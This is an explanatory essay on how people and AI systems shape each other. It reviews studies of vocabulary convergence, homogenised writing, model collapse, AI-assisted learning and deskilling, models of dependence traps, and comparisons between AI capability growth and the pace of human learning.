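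Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, studied 1.29 million abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers publicly named them as signs of ChatGPT. The decline began before the May release of GPT-4o, the newer model that some other researchers credited for it. Geng and Trotta think authors noticed the warnings and started removing the words.

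Meanwhile "significant" kept rising, perhaps because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. "Is" and "are" kept falling, although *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) had found that their use was quite stable before 2023. Authors seem to resist only the influence they notice. The models also change, and *Beyond Via* (2026) found that different models favor different words. For example, every model it tested except GPT-5 Nano strongly favors "furthermore". A researcher who tracks a fixed list of words may therefore mistake a change of model for a loss of influence.

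The trend extends beyond English. Juzek took the 20 words that the model overused most in each of 34 languages and compared how often they appeared in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Their use rose by 15.1 per cent on average, while the use of words that the model and journalists had used equally often fell by 4.5 per cent. The AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. Because the model was newer than the news, it might have learned from journalists a word that became popular in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. Juzek reports similar results with other versions of the model, which makes this less likely. But the rise may also reflect AI-written text in some of the articles.

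Some loss of variety in language began before chatbots. Writers often leave traces of their native language in their English, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a program could detect them in scientific papers. The program's score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points from the period before neural networks to the period after language models arrived. The biggest drop came with neural machine translation, and the later drop, after language models arrived, was too small to be statistically significant. For Chinese authors, the traces stayed as clear or became clearer. Someone comparing papers from before and after 2022 could easily blame ChatGPT for a trend that older software had started.

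### Building a language together

Word counts show that two vocabularies have grown more alike, but they show little about how people and machines adapt to each other in conversation. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an invented language that had names such as "watopo" and "pikuku" for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. At first the names were random, with no part that meant "blue" or "two". Each player learned 15 names, then played a game in which one partner named a picture and the other picked it out from four. The players could change the names during the game.

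Fifteen pairs of people raised their success rate from 52 to 80 per cent over four rounds. Fifteen people who played with Llama 3, a language model, succeeded 66 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Pairs of models had developed longer names and often used the same name for different pictures, so only 62 per cent of their names were unique, compared with 84 per cent for pairs of people. The languages that people and the model made together were closer to those made by pairs of people, with shorter and more varied names.

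In this game, the machine adapted more than the people did. Its record of the language was a list of names in its prompt, and each new name replaced the old one, so earlier names didn't interfere with later ones. The researchers never retrained the model, and its adaptations lasted only as long as the game.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with English. Partners took turns describing tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes, so that the other could pick out the right one. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks. Pairs of people soon settle on a nickname such as "leaping dancer".

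| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct in last block | Words per description in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, while GPT-5 described its geometry in detail. Pairs of people worked well together, as did pairs of GPT-5s. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as brief as a human partner's, and 59 per cent of its partners took it for a person. It also became somewhat more accurate, but mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people.

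The pictures probably explain the difference between the two experiments. Llama 3 received the shape, colour and number as a written list, so it always agreed with its partner about what was there. A tangram can look like a dancer to one player and a set of triangles to another. Machines can therefore match people's words and message length without seeing what people see, and counting uses of "delve" would not reveal the difference. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models on examples of people settling on shorter expressions, and the models improved considerably but remained below the human level.

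### When suggestions make people sound alike

People can also become more alike by using the same machine. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss about taking leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions often favoured pizza, sushi and Christmas, though the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context.

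The AI suggestions helped both groups write faster, but the Indians accepted more of them, edited them in more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one. Their essays became more like the Americans', and with AI some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might.

Some of this likeness arises automatically. AI supplied about 53 per cent of the characters in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent in the Americans'. Suppose we could place every writing style on a line, with the model at 0, the average American at 4 and the average Indian at 10. These positions are invented. If a share $\lambda$ of a text comes from the model, a writer at $x$ moves to

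$$x' = (1-\lambda)x$$

The Americans would move to 2.3 and the Indians to 4.7, shrinking the gap between them from 6 to 2.4. This could happen without any change in the writers' own habits. To check for such a change, the researchers would have needed to test the writers again without suggestions, as Yakura and colleagues did with their speakers.

The effect on published text could be large even if it doesn't last. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote essays with an AI model produced a less varied set of arguments. Short stories in a study by Doshi and Hauser showed the same tendency. The review also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that AI kept the main content but made the writing more uniform and less complex. This would do no harm in many business emails, but it matters more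 when the way something is written carries part of its meaning, as in an account of a family festival.

### When models learn from models

Text that people publish with AI also becomes training data for later models. If developers train each new model mostly on the output of the last one, rare words and constructions can disappear. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2024.

For example, suppose a rare word appears three times in the first training set. Each model reproduces word frequencies accurately, and the next training set is a random sample of its output. The word will appear about three times in that sample on average, but there is a probability of $e^{-3}$, or 5 per cent, that it won't appear at all. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. The chance that the word has disappeared reaches 39 per cent after five generations and 60 per cent after ten. Real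 models lose rare forms faster if they also produce common ones too often.

Human text changes this result. If a tenth of every training set is new human writing that uses the word as often as before, that writing will contain the word 0.3 times per set on average. A word that has vanished then has a 26 per cent chance of coming back in the next generation. In the long run it would be missing from about three training sets in ten, but it would never be lost permanently. In the loop of models and user preferences that Wei and colleagues analysed, the outcome also depended on whether outside data was added.

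Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention a second safeguard, which Smith and colleagues proposed in reply to Shumailov. Language must stay expressive enough for people to communicate, so a model that people talk to should face pressure to keep useful distinctions. This seems right for common needs, but it would not preserve a regional word that most users can do without.

Yakura and colleagues doubt that human language can still serve as an independent source, because people now pick up words from the models. Their own results make the problem look less urgent, since podcasters used more of the words ChatGPT overuses but no fewer of the words it underuses. Human speech still seems to contain the forms that models might lose. Developers will have more trouble finding human writing than human speech, because they often cannot tell which sentences on the web a machine wrote.

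### Codes of their own

Convergence might also be temporary. In his 2023 Ribbonfarm essay *Life After Language*, Venkatesh Rao argues that AI systems have no good reason to communicate with each other in human language. If one person's AI expands a few notes into an email and the recipient's AI condenses it again, writing the email in English serves no purpose. Rao expects the machines to exchange their internal representations directly, because these can carry more information. They would use human language only as a "last-mile" tool for dealing with people.

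He even suggests that everyone might develop a private language with their own assistant, which would translate whatever they wanted to read. There could then be eight billion languages with one human speaker each. People would still talk directly for company and intimacy, perhaps more through gestures and feelings than words.

The first part of the argument is already partly true, since computers have always exchanged most of their data in formats few people can read. But one of Rao's readers, Brian Slesinsky, gave several reasons why AI systems might keep using English. There is plenty of English text to train them on, it works across systems from different companies, and a new version can read what an old one wrote. People can also read the records when something goes wrong or ends up in court. The pairs of GPT-5 in the tangram game kept using long English descriptions, though nothing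 in the game rewarded brevity. Firms that pay for every message do have an incentive to shorten them, so Rao may be right wherever speed matters more than human inspection.

His eight billion private languages seem much less likely. Another reader compared them to Lisp, a programming language that makes it easy to invent new languages. Once other people had to use code written in these languages, programmers usually rewrote it in a more standard one. The studies of AI suggestions also indicate that people will write more alike because they share a few assistants. Personal assistants could reverse this, but only if people wanted to depend on one company's software to make themselves understood.

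Every's short essay *After automation* agrees with Rao that language is a poor way into a model, but draws a different conclusion. It compares AI to an animal with other senses and proposes that machines present what they detect in forms people can perceive, such as a watch's gentle tug toward home. The essay describes this as making machines adapt to people, yet it also expresses the hope that AI will teach people to "speak" as it does. The wearer of the watch would still have to learn what each tug meant, as Palm's customers had to learn Graffiti.

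### What would settle the question

Researchers could learn much more by recording the same people over many years and comparing groups that differ in how much they use AI. Suppose frequent chatbot users go from saying a word 10 times per million words to 16, while people who rarely use chatbots go from 10 to 12. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, ordinary language change accounts for two of the six extra uses and AI for the other four. The podcast study made a rough comparison like this between science and sports podcasts, but nobody knows how much each speaker used ChatGPT.

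People who choose to use chatbots may differ from those who don't, so a randomized experiment would be better. With users' consent, a company could give randomly chosen groups versions of a model that prefer different synonyms, and researchers could record the users' conversations with friends a few years later. They would probably still underestimate the effect, because people who avoid chatbots hear new words from people who use them, which makes the groups more alike. Researchers could reduce this problem by including communities that have little contact with the main users of AI, or whose language the models handle badly.

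The recordings would show how people's speech had changed, but measuring convergence also requires a record of the machines. Podcasters and chatbots both started using "delve" less at about the same time, and a comparison made only in 2026 would miss both changes. Researchers therefore need to compare each year's speech with that year's models and with older models that no longer change. In 2040 they can include GPT-3.5 only if somebody has kept a working copy.

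## Do people gain or lose ability by using machines?

Picking up the word "delve" from a chatbot does not make anyone more or less capable. To find out whether machines change what people can do, researchers have to test ability directly, and the answer depends on which kind of ability they test:

- *Aided performance* is how well people do a task with the machine.
- *Unaided performance* is how well they do it after losing access to the machine.
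- *Learning* is how well they acquire a skill they did not have before.

Research on human-machine teams and on skill levelling mostly measures aided performance, which can rise while unaided performance and learning stay the same or fall. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a study in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data science with it but not after they lost access. They were no worse off than before because they had never had the skill, whereas a doctor who used to spot tumours and now misses them without AI has lost a skill. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what people could do before they used AI.

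*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why there is so little evidence about learning. Records of everyday AI use cover many people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. A firm's output could therefore rise for years while its trainees learned very little, and its usage records would not show this.

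### Learning from a stronger player

The best evidence that machines can make people more capable comes from board games, where programs have been stronger than people for years and professional games leave a record of every move.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and new moves became associated with better play. Since players can't consult a program during a professional game, their unaided play improved.

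The programs reached the whole profession at about the same time, so there was no comparable group of players without them, and other changes in training may explain part of the improvement. A program also rated the moves, so players who memorised the openings it rated highest would score well even if they did not fully understand them.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that may go beyond ordinary human play, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved, but there was no comparison group, so practice alone may account for some of the gain. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters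 went on to win more games.

People can also adapt to a machine to beat it. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) uses Go to illustrate how each side responds to the other's last change. Two games after AlphaGo's move 37, Lee Sedol adopted a risky strategy and won with an equally unexpected move 78, although he lost the match. Later, researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained a program to find weaknesses in Go programs stronger than any human. It found one, and the researchers taught amateurs to exploit it and win.

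Frisch and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment about co-evolution and ran no experiments. The amateurs gained only a narrow ability, since a trick that exploits a weakness in one type of program may be useless against a person who anticipates it. They also needed a machine to find that weakness.

In all these cases, the machine gave the players something to study, but they still had to choose their own moves, whereas a student can have a chatbot solve the problem.

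### Practising with the answers available

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when students can do that. As PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but did not reveal the answer. All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives these results:

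| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with students without AI | Test score, compared with students without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Both programs would have looked very successful to a teacher who saw only the practice results. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. The trial took place in one school with an early version of GPT-4, and it lasted only four sessions, so it can't show whether students would eventually learn to use the chatbot better.

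AI help can also teach people mathematics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, about as much as those who received hints from human tutors, while those with no help improved by 1.85 per cent. This 17 per cent compares people with their own earlier scores, whereas the 17 per cent for the Turkish students compares them with their classmates. The comparison groups also differed, because the Turkish students without AI still had their textbooks and notes.

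These results seem to differ depending on how much work the machine leaves to the learner. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites decision-making experiments that support this. People who received an AI's explanation but had to reach their own decision learned from it. Those who received a direct recommendation made better decisions at the time but learned less. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints, so that they try the problem first.

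### Programmers who asked for explanations

Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something they might need at work. They recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library of Python code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it ran out of time.

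Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
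| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People could ask the AI to write the code and still learn, provided they then tried to understand it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

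Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect that newer coding agents, which need fewer instructions, would leave people with even less understanding. They also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In one pilot study, 35 per cent of the group that was supposed to work unaided used it anyway.

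### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for effects after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. A randomly chosen group worked with GPT-5, which had been given each problem and, for the fractions, the solution. They then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems, which people could skip without penalty.

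| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably ended up with a larger share of able people. In the next experiment, everyone took a short test before receiving any help, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

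In each experiment, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the fall in correct answers, so some of the apparent loss of ability may have come from people being less willing to try. That matters for learning. But the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and the effect might disappear quickly if people had a reason to make an effort.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter here too. In the improved fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, close to the control group's 77. But people who said they had not used AI at all solved 89 per cent, even though the control group had not used it either. They were most likely more capable or more motivated, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

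Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. They see it as possible evidence for gradual disempowerment, but doing badly for a quarter of an hour is very different from losing influence over society.

### Losing a skill already learned

Most of these people were learning or practising a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at experts. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark likely adenomas on the screen.

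*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors. After 12 weeks of using AI, the doctors found adenomas 21 per cent less often when they worked without it. At that rate, a doctor who used to find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients would find them in 22.

This is the most direct evidence of deskilling, because the doctors already had the skill and were tested on their real work. But the study was observational, and without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, it is hard to rule out that the later patients were different or that the doctors were busier. The study also doesn't show whether patients were worse off overall, since AI may have found growths that the same doctors would have missed without it.

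### How a population could get stuck

People might recover from a small loss of skill, because those who notice it can practise. In October 2026, Frigerio and colleagues modelled when this would fail. In their model, people repeatedly choose between working alone and using AI. Their skill improves with practice and declines with reliance on AI. AI work also loses value as more people produce similar things.

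Person $i$ has an unaided skill $s_i$ between a minimum $\eta$ and 1. If $x$ is the share of people who use AI, then working alone and working with AI bring these rewards:

$$\pi_H = b_h s_i, \qquad \pi_A = b_a - cx^{\alpha}$$

Here $b_h$ is the value of fully skilled human work, $b_a$ is the benefit of AI when hardly anyone else uses it, and $c$ is the loss from crowding. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how the loss grows, and is 1 in the example below. Skill changes at a speed $\varepsilon$:

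$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \begin{cases}\varepsilon(1-s_i) & \text{when working alone}\\ \varepsilon(\eta-s_i) & \text{when using AI}\end{cases}$$

From time to time, each person compares rewards with someone chosen at random and tends to copy whoever is doing better. People also occasionally switch for no particular reason, at a rate $m$. In a simplified version, everyone who works alone has the population's average skill $s$, and the whole model reduces to two equations:

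$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \varepsilon\big[1-(1-\eta)x-s\big]$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\big[b_a-cx^{\alpha}-b_h s\big]+m(1-2x)$$

Suppose that $b_h = 1$, $\eta = 0$, $c = 0.25$ and $m = 0.002$. In the long run, average skill is then $1-x$. If AI slowly becomes more useful, and later slowly becomes less useful, the equations give these shares of AI users:

| Benefit of AI ($b_a$) | AI users while the benefit is rising | AI users while it is falling |
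|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The population jumps to high AI use when the benefit passes about 0.925, but returns to low use only when the benefit falls below about 0.325. Just before the jump, about 5 per cent of people use AI, mostly through random switching, although skilled work is still slightly more rewarding. Beyond 0.925, random switching pushes the share past 10 per cent. Average skill then falls below 0.9, AI becomes more rewarding than working alone, and people copy its users. The copying reduces skill further and makes AI even more attractive.

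By the time the AI's benefit falls again, almost everyone has lost the skill, so working alone brings almost no reward. An AI with a benefit of 0.6 gives a reward of only 0.35 after crowding. A skilled population would reject it because working alone gives nearly 1, while a dependent population keeps using it. The jump to dependence leaves people worse off by the model's measure, because the typical reward falls from about 0.95 to 0.68.

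In this simplified version, someone who gives up AI gets only the low average skill, however much they practise. This exaggerates the trap, because real people benefit from their own practice. If the skill recovered halfway in a month, someone who practised for two months would be back to three quarters of full skill. Working alone would then yield 0.75, more than twice what using AI yields in the example.

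### Skilled and dependent groups

Frigerio and colleagues therefore also track each person's skill separately. The result depends on how quickly skills change compared with how often people switch between AI and working alone. They measure this with

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the combined rate of switching in both directions. If people switch often, $\rho$ is small and everyone's skill stays close to the average. If they stick with one choice, $\rho$ is large and those who work alone stay skilled while AI users lose their skill. The average gap between the two groups is approximately

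$$(1-\eta)\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

For example, suppose an unpractised skill halves in two months and people's choices typically last about six months. Then $\rho$ is about 2.1, and the gap is about two thirds of the full range of skill. If choices last only a few days, the gap is a few per cent of that range.

This gap weakens the trap, because people who work alone keep earning well even when average skill is low. With $\rho$ at about 1, the population jumps to high AI use when the benefit reaches about 0.96 and returns when it falls to about 0.79, far sooner than in the simplified version. The trap disappears once $\rho$ exceeds about 2.8.

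But the population can instead split into a high-skill group and a low-skill group. In one example from Frigerio and colleagues, about 40 per cent of people use AI and average skill is 0.6. When people switch often, more than nine in ten have a skill between 0.45 and 0.75. When $\rho$ is about 3, by their formula, 46 per cent of people have a skill above 0.9 and 27 per cent have a skill below 0.1. Average skill and AI use are the same in both populations, so national averages would not reveal the split. Skill levelling could also hide it, because the two groups' work might look equally good when they have AI's help.

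AI help that erodes skill less could prevent the trap. If AI users kept at least 73 per cent of full skill, there would be no trap even in the simplified version. When $\rho$ is 1, keeping about 47 per cent would be enough. The design of a tutor could therefore affect a whole society, if help that makes people think preserves skill over years as well as it seems to in a lesson.

More varied AI output could have the opposite effect, because it reduces crowding and gives people less reason to stop using AI. When $\rho$ is 1, reducing $c$ from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changes the point at which people adopt AI, but lowers their return point from 0.79 to 0.65.

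The model leaves out a good deal. In it, AI never improves or learns from the work people produce. There is only one task, anyone can compare rewards with anyone else, and people don't plan ahead. AI use can only reduce skill or slow its loss, so the model can't account for the Go players who learned from a program.

In the model, an AI user's reward also does not depend on skill, which is unrealistic for a programmer who has to find the errors in AI-written code. If skilled people get more out of AI, losing the skill also makes AI less useful. Workers who depend on AI would then gain even less from it, though they might still be unable to do without it.

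### How quickly skills come back

Frigerio and colleagues assume that people can always recover by practising. Park and colleagues take a much gloomier view in their model of human capability $H$ and the share of work $D$ that people delegate to AI:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+h_0)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)D(1-D)+\delta D^2(1-D)$$

People learn at a rate $\alpha$ by doing work themselves and forget at a rate $\beta$ when they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own ($\gamma$) and when others delegate ($\delta$). With the constant $h_0 = 0.01$, people with no ability can still learn.

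In simulations, human capability stays above 0.8 while $K$ is below 0.8, then falls to about 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$. Park and colleagues call this the "enrichment paradox" because a better machine causes human ability to collapse. Requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI raises capability at $K = 0.90$ from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full capability.

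The threshold near 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people in which chance pushes some of them into dependence, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been observed in practice. In the equations alone, a fully skilled society remains stable until $K$ reaches 1. They estimate from exam and programming scores that $K$ was already 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but exam scores are a poor guide to how much work people can safely delegate.

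The evidence behind the forgetting rates is also weak. Park and colleagues treat the 38 per cent of airline pilots who failed basic awareness tasks as a 38 per cent loss of ability, and turn a correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial memory into a 30 per cent decline. They also fit the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model matches the scores closely, but it uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI, and many other things changed in schools over those years.

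The assumption about relearning matters most. In Park and colleagues' model, people without AI learn about 25 times faster with half of full skill than with none, so a society that has lost a skill recovers extremely slowly. Park and colleagues warn that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, people recover fastest when they have lost the most. The colonoscopy study and the three sets of experiments on AI help didn't retest people after renewed practice, so they don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

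Researchers could have doctors who had become worse at colonoscopy work without AI for another 12 weeks, and track how many adenomas they found. If the doctors improved quickly, that would be evidence against the more pessimistic model for people who once had the skill. It would be weaker evidence about a generation that had never learned the skill, because their ability to learn it would depend on whether there were still teachers who had it.

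## Can people keep pace with machines?

Even if the doctors who got worse at colonoscopy recovered their skill after twelve weeks without AI, the AI would have improved in that time too. To keep pace, people have to improve fast enough to keep contributing something that machines can't do as well without them.

### How fast machines improve

The best-known measure of machine progress is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

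$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026, METR warned that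 it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

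Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and the human times are for someone new to the project. The November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

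OpenAI's latest release is similarly uneven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

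Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, he found real-world time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

If the real-world horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would make up a 33-fold difference in about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. An employee's difficult request may be ambiguous or impossible, and Naam's adjustment for this is uncertain, but his comparison is still a good reason not to read "a working week" as a description of what AI can do in an office.

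### How fast people change

People can learn to use a tool in minutes, as did those who wrote longer prompts for a better image generator. Working habits can change within months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October the typical OpenAI researcher ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Expertise takes much longer to build, and institutions take even longer.

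| Human change | Typical time | Doublings of the AI horizon, at 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short training course | 3 months | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A university degree | 3 years | 5 | 10 |
| A school education | 12 years | 21 | 40 |
| A human generation | 25 years | 43 | 83 |

After ten doublings from a working week, machines would be able to do tasks that take a person about twenty years. Nobody has measured performance on tasks that long, and the figures in the lower rows are too extreme to be forecasts. But even at the slower rate, a student who chooses a degree because machines are bad at the subject may find that machines have become good at it by graduation. A genetic programme like Hsu's would take at least as long as the period in the last row.

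Cultural change has raised measured human ability. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Literacy spread from roughly one adult in eight in 1820 to nearly nine in ten today. These gains took generations, and the rise in test scores has since stalled or reversed in some rich countries.

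The two speeds are hard to compare directly, because a machine with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. People also have no fixed horizon. A scientist can work on one problem for thirty years, remember what failed, and change the goal along the way. The table shows how little time people have to adjust their training, but not when people stop being useful. To find that out, we need cases in which people and machines have worked together while the machines improved.

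### Chess with a human partner

Chess has the longest record of this kind. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both players and so cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage, an early case of skill levelling.

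In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also used machines. They were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and what to do when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that working well with a machine could matter more than strength at chess.

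This became a favourite argument for partnership. Kevin Kelly, in his 2016 book *The Inevitable*, reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament human-computer teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42. That lead was already modest, and chess programs have become far stronger since. In correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and the main international federation allows them to use programs, players in recent world championship finals have drawn nearly all their games. A person can still choose openings and manage the computers, but very few mistakes are left to exploit.

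A simple model shows why a partner's contribution shrinks. Suppose a machine gives a wrong answer with probability $e$. A person who checks it catches a share $u$ of the wrong answers, but also overrules a share $w$ of the right ones and makes them wrong. The pair's error rate is then

$$e(1-u) + (1-e)w$$

which is lower than the machine's own only if

$$w < \frac{e}{1-e}\,u$$

For someone who catches half of the machine's errors and always corrects them, the limits are as follows:

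| Machine's error rate | Share of right answers the person can overrule before doing harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

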